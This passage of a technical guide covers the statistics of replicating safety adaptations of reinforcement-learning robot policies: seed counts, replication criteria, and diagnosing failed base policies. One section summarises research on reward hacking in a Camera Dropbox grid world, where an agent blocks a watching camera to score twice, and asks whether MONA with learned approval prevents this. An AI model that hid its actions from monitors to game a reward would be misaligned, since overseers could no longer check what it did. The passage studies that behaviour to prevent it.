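Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide that appears above under its subtitle *What Broke & Why*, gives a much more demanding estimate. It uses a standard formula for comparing two groups of training runs:

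n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × 2σ²/Δ².

Here n is the number of seeds in each group, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. For a 5% two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per group, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99. Halving Δ roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed.

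A caption in the guide describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, but the table above it calls the same result only suggestive, and the formula requires 16 seeds.

Only the spread between independent runs can serve as σ. Verma warns against using the spread between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of a test set. The robot team would make this mistake if it used the standard error of 3 from its 100 episodes.

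The 99-seed figure applies to a design that compares unrelated runs, with a gain less than half the standard deviation between seeds. When each adapted policy is compared with its own base policy, the variance of the paired differences replaces 2σ², which can greatly reduce the number of seeds needed. In one experiment, MultiBERTs compared five language models halfway through training with the same five at the end. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 points on one task (p < 0.001) and by 1.1 points on another (p = 0.141). The smaller gain gave stronger evidence because it varied less between models, although a bootstrap with only five models probably makes both p-values too small.

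Reducing σ also lowers the number of base policies needed. Verma reports that storing model parameters with 4 bits each cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the number of seeds needed in one case from 56 to six or seven. The robot team can't do the same, because changing base training would also change the recipe under test. It can instead reduce σ by running more evaluation episodes, which leaves the recipe unchanged.

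#### Whether seeds differ more than measurement noise

Before attributing a difference to base policies, the team should check that it isn't evaluation noise. Cowling trained robot policies to imitate human demonstrations, then tested them on a physical arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. Each test consisted of ten attempts, one from each of ten ball placements. When Cowling tested the same saved policy twice, the two scores differed by 2 successes on average, which is close to the average difference of 1.8 heads between two sets of ten coin tosses. Scores of 5 and 7 from two training seeds are therefore very little evidence that the seeds differ.

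Cowling's test compares the spread of block scores with the spread that chance alone would produce. If k blocks of ten attempts have scores x₁ to x_k and an overall success rate p, the ratio is

[Σ(x_i − 10p)² / (10p(1 − p))] / (k − 1).

A ratio near 1 means chance can explain the differences. A larger ratio means seeds or repeated tests differ more than chance would explain. To compare the seeds themselves, Cowling also uses an exact test, which gives the probability of a split this uneven if every seed had the same success rate.

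For example, one training seed of the Diffusion Policy type, given 100 demonstrations, succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts. The two seeds together succeeded in 6 of 30, so the other seed succeeded in 6 of 10. The three blocks of ten attempts therefore had 0, 0 and 6 successes. The variance of these counts is 7.5 times the binomial variance expected at the overall success rate of 20%. If both seeds had the same success rate, the probability that all six successes would fall in the second seed's ten attempts is 0.00035.

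This is one of the most uneven results in the study, so its low probability is weaker evidence than it would be for a comparison chosen in advance. Even so, evaluation noise is an unlikely explanation. Both seeds learned from the same demonstrations, so new demonstrations could have added more variation.

### Results from five new robots

The robot team trains six base policies. One has a mean cost of 28, below the eligibility threshold of 40, so the team sets it aside. It adapts each of the other five once:

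| Base policy | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction | Return kept | Gates failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 21 | 37 | 94% | None |
| 2 | 63 | 24 | 39 | 91% | None |
| 3 | 55 | 23 | 32 | 83% | Task |
| 4 | 66 | 37 | 29 | 93% | Safety |
| 5 | 61 | 24 | 37 | 92% | None |
| Mean | 60.6 | 25.8 | 34.8 | 90.6% | |

All five pass the attribution gate.

**The average reduction.** The five reductions have a standard deviation of 4.15, so their mean has a standard error of 4.15/√5 = 1.85. For five observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, and the interval is

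34.8 ± 2.78 × 1.85, or 29.7 to 39.9.

The recipe therefore produces a large average reduction. Pairing each adapted policy with its base policy makes this estimate more precise. If the team had treated the two sets of policies as unrelated groups, the standard error would have been 3.4.

A simple bootstrap of the five reductions would give an interval of roughly 31 to 38. It is about a third narrower, which illustrates why the team shouldn't rely on the bootstrap with so few base policies.

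**The next robot.** The prediction interval has to include the variation between robots as well as the uncertainty in the mean:

34.8 ± 2.78 × 4.15 × √(1 + 1/5), or 22.2 to 47.4.

A robot that started at a cost of 60 would end at 38 with a reduction of 22, well over the budget of 25, and at 13 with a reduction of 47. The team can be fairly certain of the average reduction, but can't tell from it whether the next robot will meet the budget.

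The mean adapted cost is 25.8, slightly over the budget of 25, although four of the five robots are within it. The mean's 95% interval runs from 17.9 to 33.7, so the recipe's true average could be above or below the budget. A prediction interval for the next robot's adapted cost would run from 6.4 to 45.2, but it depends heavily on assuming that costs are normally distributed, which is doubtful when four of them lie between 21 and 24 and the fifth is 37.

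The average return is misleading in the opposite direction. The robots kept 90.6% of their return on average, above the 90% threshold, but the third robot kept only 83%.

The adapted robots differ in how safe they are. Each mean cost has a standard error of about 3, so chance alone would give the adapted costs a variance of about 9. Their actual variance is 40.7, which is 4.5 times as large. Chance would produce a ratio at least that large in only about one in a thousand studies.

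For the reductions, by contrast, noise alone could explain the variation between base policies. Each reduction is the difference between two noisy means, so if the errors in those means are independent, noise alone would give a variance of about 18. The observed variance is 17.2, a ratio of 0.96. The team therefore has no evidence that the adaptation works better on some of these base policies than on others, although a test with five policies could miss a moderate difference. The prediction interval for the reduction also includes this noise, so it describes the next measured reduction rather than the next true reduction.

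#### The sign test

The sign test doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution. It assumes that the base policies are independent and asks how surprising the directions of the changes would be if cost were equally likely to rise or fall. Cost fell on all five robots, and the probability of that is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.031.

This is a one-sided result. If the team had planned to count five increases as equally notable, the probability would be 2/32, or 0.063. With four base policies, decreases in all four would have a one-sided probability of 1/16, or 0.063, so five is the smallest number that can pass a one-sided 5% test. Four decreases out of five would have been weak evidence, since four or more occur by chance with probability 6/32, or 0.19.

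The comparison with the control adaptation is more informative. The adapted policy had the lower cost on all five robots, which again gives a probability of 1/32. However, the test does not account for the size of each change, so five reductions of 1 would give the same probability as five reductions of 35.

#### How many future robots would pass?

Three of the five robots pass every gate, but the study's rule requires at least four to claim replication. With only five results, the share of future robots that would pass is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for three passes out of five is 15% to 95%.

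This estimate, like the others, covers only eligible base policies. Leaving out the sixth robot didn't bias the average, because the team had set the threshold in advance and applied it using only information from before adaptation.

### When no violations occur

Some safety results are counts of rare events, such as collisions, and the count is often zero. If a policy has a probability p of a violation in each episode, the probability of none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

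p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 100 episodes without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,000, the limit is about 0.3%.

The limit applies only to the policy used in those episodes. Suppose one in five robots trained by the recipe collides in 10% of its episodes after adaptation, while the others never collide. There is a 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 probability that a sample of five robots includes none of those that collide. The team would then see 500 episodes without a collision and might report a limit of 3/500, or 0.6%. That would be correct for the average rate of the five robots tested, but a fifth of future robots would have a collision rate more than 16 times the reported limit.

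The upper limit on a failure rate is higher when episodes aren't independent, even for a single policy or group of policies. In the maze tests of Findeisen and colleagues, one set of unfiltered drones touched no wall in 108 flights, which would give an upper limit of 2.7% if all the flights were independent. Those flights probably amount to only about 18 separate outcomes, so the limit is closer to 15%.

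The team can apply the same calculation to the recipe by counting base policies instead of episodes. Even if all five robots had passed every gate, up to 45% of future robots could still fail, at 95% confidence. (The approximation 3/n is inaccurate for so few robots and would give 60%.) To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of eligible base policies pass, the team would need to test 29 and have all of them pass.

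## Deciding whether the result replicated

Three of the robot team's five new robots pass every gate, but the study rule requires four. The adaptation did reduce the cost of all five robots, by an average of 34.8, compared with 38 on the first robot. The team could present these results as a close replication or a failed one, depending on the criterion.

Researchers in other fields have the same problem. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, point out that defining replication becomes difficult when someone has to decide which results count as the "same". Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, found 50 ways to assess reproducibility and concluded that no single one is best, because they address different questions. The statistical study *Evaluation of replication success* also finds no consensus on how to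 judge whether a replication succeeded.

### Success rates in psychology and cancer biology

Two large projects show how much the choice matters. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers. Both projects applied several criteria to the same replications:

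| Criterion for success | Psychology | Cancer biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | Not used | 79% |
| Same direction and statistically significant | 36% | 43% |
| Original estimate inside the replication's 95% interval | 47% | 18% |
| Replication estimate inside the original's 95% interval | Not used | 43% |
| Replication estimate inside a 95% prediction interval from the original | 77% | 58% |
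| Pooled estimate statistically significant | 68% | 62% |
| Replication team's own judgement | 39% | Not used |

The cancer figures cover effects that the original papers reported as positive and gave numbers for. The percentages are based on slightly different sets of studies because some criteria need statistics that not every study provides.

The 77% comes from a reanalysis in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (Patil, Peng and Leek, 2016). Public discussion of the psychology project had centred on the 36%. Simply Statistics' *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015) objected that many of the studies had small samples and modest effects, so readers should first ask what repeating such studies would normally produce.

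The projects' results are more consistent on effect size. In psychology, the average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. In cancer biology, the median effect fell by 85%, and only 3 of 97 replications found an effect at least as large as the original. Whichever criterion one uses, the original studies clearly tended to overestimate their effects.

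### An original effect of 12 and a replication of 5

A hypothetical example, unrelated to the five robots, shows why the criteria disagree. An original study finds that an adaptation reduces cost by 12 more than a control adaptation does. A replication finds an extra reduction of 5. Each estimate has a standard error of 3.

Under the most common criterion, the replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Heyard and colleagues cite a review in which 44 of 50 published psychology replications used agreement in significance. The original effect is 12/3 = 4 standard errors from zero, beyond the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The replication fails this criterion because its effect is only 5/3 = 1.67 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval, −0.9 to 10.9, includes zero.

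But this compares each study with zero and never compares the studies with each other. The difference between them is 7, and its standard error is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, so

z = 7/4.24 = 1.65.

If both studies had the same true effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time. A significant original result and a nonsignificant replication therefore don't establish that the effect was different. With the same standard errors, an original estimate of 6 would be significant and a replication estimate of 5.7 would not, although the two are almost identical. If the true effect were 6 in both studies, only one of the two results would be significant in about half of such pairs.

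A larger replication makes this less likely, but researchers often misjudge how large it has to be. They usually choose a sample size that would give a high chance of detecting the effect the original study reported. Vu (2023) shows theoretically that replication rates should then fall short of their target. If a team plans for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 12 but the true effect is 8, the actual chance is about 58%. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn estimates that even if every original study had 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting its effect), one in five replications described as having 80% power would have less than 50%.

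The same reservation applies to the psychology project. If the original estimates were accurate, its replications had an average power of 92% and should have produced about 89 significant results among the 97 original positive findings. The project found 35, which is strong evidence against the original estimates but doesn't show that the other 62 effects were absent.

#### Intervals around each result

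The replication also fails if its 95% interval must contain the original estimate, since −0.9 to 10.9 excludes 12. This criterion treats 12 as exact, although it has the same standard error as the replication. Two equally precise studies of the same effect would meet the criterion 83% of the time, not 95%. For 73 of the psychology studies, the Open Science Collaboration calculated an expected rate of 78.5% and observed a rate of 41.1%.

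An imprecise replication is also more likely to pass this criterion. With a standard error of 6, the replication's interval would run from −6.8 to 16.8, and the replication would count as a success because the interval includes 12, even though it also includes zero. The same effect appears in cancer biology, where only 18% of the original estimates lay inside the replication's interval, but 43% of the replication estimates lay inside the original's, which was usually wider because the original samples were smaller.

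A prediction interval allows for error in both studies. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, define it as the range of results to expect from a replication when only sampling error separates it from the original. For the invented pair, it is

12 ± 1.96 × 4.24, or 3.7 to 20.3.

The replication estimate of 5 is inside the interval, so the replication succeeds. This result must agree with the z of 1.65, because both calculations compare the same difference with the same standard error.

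This criterion is weak when the original is imprecise, because almost any replication result will fall inside the prediction interval. If the original had found 6, its interval would run from −2.3 to 14.3, and a replication that found no effect would count as a success. The 77% in psychology therefore means that most replications were statistically compatible with the originals, not that 77% of the effects were real.

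#### Effects too small for the original to detect

Simonsohn (2015), in *Small telescopes*, judges a replication by whether the effect is large enough for the original study to have detected. The benchmark is the effect that the original had a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 4.6 if the original's standard error was 3. The replication fails if its estimate is significantly below this benchmark.

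An estimate of 5 is above 4.6, so the replication provides no evidence of failure. The estimate isn't significantly above zero either, so it doesn't confirm the effect. The replication is too noisy, with a standard error of 3. It could have failed a one-sided 5% test against 4.6 only if its estimate had been below −0.3, meaning that the adaptation appeared to raise the cost.

A more precise replication can give a mixed result. For example, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 is significantly above zero but also significantly below 4.6. The adaptation would then have a real effect, but the effect would be so small that the original study could have found it only by luck. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* therefore requires that a successful replication find an effect that is both significant and large enough for the original study to have detected.

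#### Pooling and equivalence

Pooling the two studies gives an estimate of 8.5 with a standard error of 2.1. The 95% interval is 4.3 to 12.7, so the pooled effect is significant and the replication succeeds. It would have succeeded even if the replication's own estimate had been zero, because the pooled effect would still have been 6, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Pooling works well if the original result is unbiased. Errington and colleagues warn that selective publication can inflate original results. Tuning a method on the original base policy creates a similar bias.

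An equivalence test can show that two effects are close enough for practical purposes. Researchers set a margin in advance, such as a difference of at most 5, and the 90% interval for the difference must lie entirely within it. In the invented pair, the interval runs from about 0 to 14, so the test does not establish equivalence. Even two identical estimates would have failed, because the interval would have run from −7 to 7. Before running the replication, researchers should check that the interval is likely to be narrow enough to fit within the margin.

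Heyard and colleagues describe a correspondence test that combines an equivalence test with a test for a difference. If neither test is significant, the result is indeterminate. That seems the best description of 12 and 5, because the studies don't contradict each other but are too imprecise to show agreement.

Equivalence tests are also useful for claims that something hasn't changed. Fifteen of the original cancer effects with usable numbers were null results, and five of those became significant when pooled with the replications. Errington and colleagues note that in a toxicity study, a null result from a small sample can give misplaced confidence in safety.

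A safety-adaptation result includes a similar claim, that the policy keeps most of its return. The five robots kept 90.6% of their return on average, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 96%. The adaptation therefore reduces return somewhat, but we can't tell from these data whether the average loss is within the permitted 10%.

#### Taking a majority of the criteria

Errington and colleagues also counted a replication as successful if it met at least three of five criteria: significance in the same direction, the two confidence-interval comparisons, the prediction interval and the pooled estimate. By this rule, 40% of the original positive effects replicated. The invented replication would fail because it meets only the last two criteria.

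A majority rule gives one answer but doesn't resolve the disagreement between criteria. In cancer biology, 13 of the 97 effects met all five criteria, 21 met none, and the criteria disagreed on the other 63. All five criteria use the same two estimates and standard errors, so meeting three of them doesn't provide three independent pieces of evidence. The robot team should choose the criterion that fits its claim before it sees the results.

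### When the original has only one base policy

Comparing two studies by their standard errors works only if each standard error accounts for every source of variation between the studies. In safety adaptation, the original study's standard error often omits some of these sources.

Suppose the original team adapted one base policy with nine seeds. The nine extra reductions averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 9, so the team reported a standard error of 9/√9 = 3. The replication adapted several new base policies, and its standard error, also 3, comes from the differences between them.

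Repeated adaptations of one base policy can't measure variation between base policies, so the original standard error is too small for this comparison. If the true effect varies between base policies with a standard deviation of 4, the correct standard error for a claim about the recipe is

√(3² + 4²) = 5.

The standard error of the difference rises from 4.2 to √(5² + 3²) = 5.8, and z falls from 1.65 to 1.2. The prediction interval for the replication widens to 0.6 to 23.4.

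The correction can change a conclusion. If the replication had found 3, the team might have announced a contradiction, because 3 is outside the original prediction interval of 3.7 to 20.3. But 3 is inside the corrected interval, so ordinary variation between base policies could explain the gap.

When Errington and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ somewhat within each pair of studies, the share of replications inside the prediction interval also rose, from 58% to 65%.

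The replication's own base policies can supply a rough value for the missing variation. The wider interval doesn't make the original result more credible.

### Four verdicts

The study rule determines only whether the robot team may claim that the result replicated. A study that does not meet the rule may have found a smaller benefit, no benefit, or too little evidence to tell, so the team also needs names for these outcomes.

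*Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* summarises the first 11 results from the early cancer replications. Four reproduced important parts of the original paper, three reproduced some parts but not others, two failed, and two could not be interpreted. A single success rate would have counted the last two as failures or left them out.

The robot team can define its verdicts through a *useful reduction*: the adapted policy's cost is at least 10 lower than the control policy's, and the policy keeps at least half of its original return. The return condition excludes robots that lower their cost by standing still. The team should write down these definitions along with its gates:

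| Verdict | Result on five eligible base policies |
|---|---|
| Replicated | At least four pass every gate |
| Partially replicated | Fewer than four pass every gate, but at least four show a useful reduction |
| Not replicated | At most one shows a useful reduction |
| Inconclusive | Two or three show a useful reduction, or the team cannot complete a valid test on five eligible base policies |

"Not replicated" requires evidence against the adaptation, an approach similar to Simonsohn's. If 80% of robots trained by the recipe would show a useful reduction, the probability of seeing one or none in five would be only 0.7%. It would be 6% for two or fewer and 26% for three or fewer, so those outcomes are weaker evidence of failure. The team could narrow the inconclusive range by using more base policies.

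Errington and colleagues point out that a finding can be replicable and still invalid if the original study and every replication share a flaw. For example, if the simulator failed to record some collisions, all five robots could pass the safety gate while still hitting things.

### The verdict on the five robots

The team's results give the following counts:

| Claim | Robots that satisfy it |
|---|---|
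| Cost falls after adaptation | 5 of 5 |
| Cost falls by at least 10 more than with the control adaptation | 5 of 5 |
| Mean cost is within the budget of 25 | 4 of 5 |
| The robot keeps at least 90% of its return | 4 of 5 |
| The robot passes every gate | 3 of 5 |

Every robot kept at least 83% of its return, so all five show a useful reduction. But the third robot lost too much return and the fourth stayed over budget, so the result fails the 4-of-5 rule and counts as a partial replication.

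The original claim was that an adapted robot meets its budget and still does its task, but the usual criteria for comparing effects cover only the average cost reduction. Using those criteria alone, the team would have reported a success, because the average reduction is in the same direction as the original and highly significant, and its 95% interval, 29.7 to 39.9, contains the original 38.

The partial verdict leaves open what share of future robots would pass every gate. Three of five passed, which gives an exact 95% interval of 15% to 95%. The probability of exactly three passes in five is 0.31 if half of all robots would pass and 0.20 if 80% would, so the result is only weak evidence for one rate over the other.

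Some individual passes are also uncertain. The second and fifth robots both have a mean cost of 24, only a third of a standard error under the budget. The fourth robot's cost of 37 is four standard errors above the budget, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain its failure.

### Whether to give a yes-or-no verdict

Some researchers would object to verdicts of this kind because a small change in the data can move a result across a threshold. If the third robot had kept 90% of its return instead of 83%, four robots would have passed every gate and the verdict would have been "replicated". The cost reductions would have been the same, and the interval for the pass rate would have moved only from 15%–95% to 28%–99%.

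Both large projects give this objection some support. After 100 replications, the Open Science Collaboration concluded that it had not established any of the effects as true or false. Errington and colleagues likewise claim "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings". On this view, a replication adds to the existing evidence, and researchers should report how much it adds.

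Heyard and colleagues classify 47 of their 50 metrics as able to express reproducibility by degree. One, called p_orig, is the p-value for the hypothesis that the original and the replication have the same true effect. For the invented pair it is about 0.10, which means 12 and 5 are mildly inconsistent, without classifying the replication as a success or a failure. In cancer biology, the median p_orig was 0.064.

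The main argument for a yes-or-no verdict is that someone has to decide whether to use the adaptation on the next robot, and an estimate with a wide interval doesn't settle that. A fixed rule also stops a disappointed team from emphasising whichever of its 15 gate results (three gates for each of five robots) look best, or from redefining "partial" to excuse a failure.

The objection to thresholds is strongest when they have no practical meaning. Nothing important changes when a p-value moves from 0.049 to 0.051, but a robot's owner may have good reasons for a cost budget of 25. The team should therefore reach its verdict using the predeclared criterion and publish the estimates and intervals with it, so that readers with a different budget can draw their own conclusions.

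A yes-or-no rule is too coarse even for making decisions, because it treats both inconclusive results and clear failures as "no". A clear failure is a reason to stop using the adaptation, while an inconclusive result is a reason to train more base policies.

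## Finding out why base policies disagree

The robot team's verdict of partial replication is final. Before anyone uses the adaptation again, though, the team wants to know why one robot's cost stopped at 37 and another kept only 83% of its return.

It makes sense to start with the easiest checks because they can make the others unnecessary. For example, if the evaluation loaded the wrong file, there is no need to compare buffers.

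1. Look for faults in the code, the seeding and the evaluation.
2. Check whether the base policy left anything to improve.
3. Check whether the policy could do the task, before and after adaptation.
4. If the method relies on a pretrained part, test that part separately.
5. Count the unsafe transitions in the buffer and see where they come from.
6. Compare the size of the update with the updates to the other base policies.
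7. Swap buffers between a base policy that passed and one that failed.

To look for faults, the team runs the saved policy on new episodes, compares the recorded hashes, and repeats the adaptation with the same seed to check whether it produces the same parameters. The worst of five results is probably partly due to bad luck, so its cost may fall slightly on new episodes.

One of the 20 race-car runs that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated had saved only its initial checkpoint. Anyone who mistook that checkpoint for a finished policy would conclude that training had achieved nothing. Seeds can also be misleading. In one test program for CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues found that reseeding affected the policy's random choices but nothing in the environment.

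The eligibility gate has excluded base policies with too little cost to remove, but it sets no upper limit on cost, so a robot can also fail because it started too far above the budget.

### Safety through incapacity

A policy can have a clean safety record because it can hardly do anything, like the simulated cars that barely moved. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes a similar problem with reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

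Camera Dropbox is a small grid world in which a camera watches the agent. The agent is supposed to score once, but it can put a box in front of the camera and score twice. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method meant to prevent such plans. The agent maximises

the expected sum of γᵏ × Approval(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) for k = 0 to h − 1,

where h is the number of steps it looks ahead. An overseer who can judge long-term consequences supplies the approval. With h = 1, only the approval of the present action counts, so a later double score gives the agent no reason to block the camera.

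The original experiments used exact approval values. Heath replaced them with two trained classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval value.

| Training | Steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | About 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
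| MONA, exact approval | About 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval, best run | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data released with the original study and ran the third. Judged on hacking alone, learned approval is as safe as exact approval. But the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Learned approval may have prevented hacking, or it may have been too weak a signal to teach the agent much.

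Measuring an ordinary agent's hacking rate after the same 1,536 steps would distinguish between these readings. If that agent already hacks often, the approval is preventing hacking, but if it doesn't hack either, the 0% isn't evidence about the approval's effect. The table doesn't give this rate because its ordinary agent trained for several hundred times as long. Training the learned-approval agent until it usually does the task would also help, since a low hacking rate would then be stronger evidence that the approval works.

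The wheeled-robot team's control adaptation is the equivalent of that ordinary agent. The team should also compare cost per target reached, which doesn't improve just because a robot does less of everything.

### A pretrained part that isn't good enough

Some methods depend on a component trained beforehand. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) use a recovery controller that takes over when a simulated robot leaves a safe region around its upright pose. Average falls during training dropped from 3,899 with PPO, a standard training algorithm, to 15 for HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), from 37,600 to 866 for the four-legged Ant, and from 17,458 to 830 for a model of the Unitree Go1. Falls decreased by factors of 255, 43 and 21, but only by factors of 21, 2 and 2.8 when falls from training the recovery controllers are included.

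On Walker2D, a two-legged walker, the outcome depended on the controller. The researchers saved 200 states in which the walker was about to fall and measured how often each controller rescued it. They then trained ten walkers with each controller:

| Recovery controller | Rescue rate | Average training falls | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | – | 37,954 | 848 |
| Deployed controller | 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
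| Second candidate | 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Weaker controller | 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The two weaker controllers caused about three times as many falls as using no controller, and the walkers learned almost nothing. A team that retrained the controller along with everything else could easily blame the base policy for this failure. The rescue test takes little computing time and needs no task training, so the team could run it before the main experiment.

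All ten runs in each row used the same saved controller, so the link between rescue rate and falls is based on only three controllers. The pass mark may also differ between robots. On Ant, in a somewhat different test, the controller completed only 70% to 91% of its recoveries, yet SafeExplorer greatly reduced falls.

A component that works well also has to be used. Under an earlier rule for when the controller should take over, 61% of falls happened in episodes where it never took over. The logs should therefore record how often each component acts.

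### The buffer and the size of the update

The number of unsafe transitions in a buffer is useful, but it doesn't show which hazard zones they come from. At a mean cost of 66, a buffer of 200 episodes contains about 13,200 unsafe steps, but if most of them come from one zone, the algorithm learns little about the others. The team should also count separate entries into each zone, find out where the adapted policy still incurs cost, and check how much data the buffer has from those places.

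Measuring the base policy and its data separately can help predict how further training will go. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied policies that first learn from stored data and then continue training with fresh experience. They compared the starting policy's return with the data's average return to predict whether later training should stay close to the policy or keep using the data. The prediction was correct in 45 of 63 settings and was the opposite of the result in 3.

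It would probably help the robot team less. A robot that collects its own buffer should have about the same return as the buffer, and the prediction was right in only two of the eight settings where Li and colleagues found the two returns about equal. For the team, a large gap would mainly be a warning that the buffer came from the wrong checkpoint.

The same hyperparameters can also change one policy much more than another. One way to measure the change is

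D = average over states s of KL(π_base(·|s) ‖ π_adapted(·|s)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The team should calculate D for every robot and for its control adaptation.

A reproduction should also check what each term in the update contributes. Tetteh and Fleming added an image-based safety signal to the rule that updates the penalty weight on cost. When they replayed the logged updates without this signal, the penalty weight differed from its original value by at most 0.00036 in any run. The signal's term never exceeded 0.005, while the typical gap between cost and budget was 15.2, and it never reversed the direction of an update. The differences between their cars must therefore have come from something else.

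### Swapping the buffers

If these checks leave both the base policy and the buffer under suspicion, the team can run a crossed experiment. It takes robot 1, which passed every gate, and robot 4, whose cost stayed at 37, and adapts each from its own buffer and from the other's. In this invented result, the buffer explains the failure:

| Mean cost after adaptation | Robot 1's buffer | Robot 4's buffer |
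|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 21 | 36 |
| Robot 4 | 23 | 37 |

Switching to robot 4's buffer raises the cost by 15 on robot 1 and by 14 on robot 4, while switching robots changes it by only 1 or 2. Here the base policy explains it instead:

| Mean cost after adaptation | Robot 1's buffer | Robot 4's buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 21 | 22 |
| Robot 4 | 36 | 37 |

The buffer and the base policy may also interact, meaning that the buffer's effect depends on the base policy. Suppose the cost on robot 1 were 21 with robot 1's buffer and 23 with robot 4's, while the cost on robot 4 were 22 and 37 with the same two buffers. Robot 4's buffer would then add 2 to the cost on robot 1 but 15 on robot 4, an interaction of 13. Neither the buffer nor the base policy alone would explain the high cost, since replacing either one would fix the problem.

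The Walker2D experiments contain a real interaction, between the recovery controller and the rule that triggers it. The table shows average training falls with the tightest setting of each rule:

| Recovery controller | Earlier trigger | Recalibrated trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 97% rescue rate | 33,003 | 9,634 |
| 58% rescue rate | 54,864 | 115,608 |

The recalibrated trigger activated the controller much more often. This reduced the number of falls by about 70% with the good controller but more than doubled it with the weak one.

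Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If each mean cost has a standard error of 3, the average effect of the buffer also has a standard error of 3, but the interaction has one of 6. Adding a standard deviation of 3 between adaptation runs, as in the earlier planning example, raises the interaction's standard error to 8.5. Using three adaptation runs per combination lowers it to 4.9, which takes 12 runs but no new base training.

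#### When a swap fails

A swapped combination can fail simply because the data came from another policy. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on Atari games. Both networks in a pair learned from the same batches in the same order, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other, passive network generally did much worse. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) later used the same pairing for agents that learn a model of their environment.

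A success after a swap is therefore more informative than a failure. In the first robot table, robot 4 reaches a cost of 23 with robot 1's buffer, so its network can learn to be safe. Robot 1's failure with robot 4's buffer is less conclusive. As a control, the team could adapt robot 1 with the buffer of robot 2, another robot that passed. If robot 1 fails again, the problem may be unfamiliar data in general.

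Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where the network caused the poor performance. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with so many updates per step that it learned poorly. A newly initialised network that started with the failed agent's replay buffer learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The data were good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them because it had overfitted to its early experience.

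### The two failed robots

Suppose the team finds no fault in robot 4's files, and 900 new episodes give a mean cost of 36. The robot kept 93% of its return, so it can still do the task. But it started with the highest cost, 66. The average reduction of 34.8 would have left it at 31.2, so about half of its original 12-point excess comes from its high starting cost and half from a smaller-than-average reduction. The smaller reduction could be due to measurement noise.

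Robot 4's buffer has plenty of unsafe steps. But after adaptation, the robot avoids the zone where it used to incur most of its cost and takes a narrow passage, where it incurs 25 of the remaining 36 points. Its buffer contains only 9 trips through that passage, compared with 240 in robot 1's. The first table above shows the results of the crossed experiment. Robot 4 reached 23 with robot 1's buffer, so its high starting cost did not prevent a larger reduction. The most likely explanation is that its own buffer had too little data on the route it takes after adaptation.

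**Robot 3** has the opposite problem. Its cost fell from 55 to 23, but it kept only 83% of its return. If it had simply done 17% less of everything, its cost would have fallen only to about 46. Inactivity therefore seems to explain only about 9 points of the 32-point drop, although the team should confirm this by counting the targets it reaches and measuring the distance it travels.

Another possibility is that training on a fixed buffer damaged the policy. In a variant of the Atari experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained network and continued training the copy on data from the frozen original. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Robot 3's control adaptation would rule this out if it kept, say, 96% of the return after an equally large update.

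The remaining possible cause is the safety signal. Suppose D is 0.11 for robot 3 and between 0.04 and 0.06 for the others, and a checkpoint saved halfway through robot 3's adaptation had a D of 0.05, a cost of 24 and 91% of the return. The adaptation may have gone on too long for this robot. The earlier checkpoint would have passed every gate, but robot 3 still counts as a failure because the team had committed to using the final checkpoint.

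### Why these explanations are still hypotheses

Anyone who compares enough measurements will find something unusual about a failed robot. On a measurement unrelated to the failure, one robot out of five has a 2/5 chance of being either the highest or the lowest. With five independent measurements, the chance that it is extreme on at least one is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

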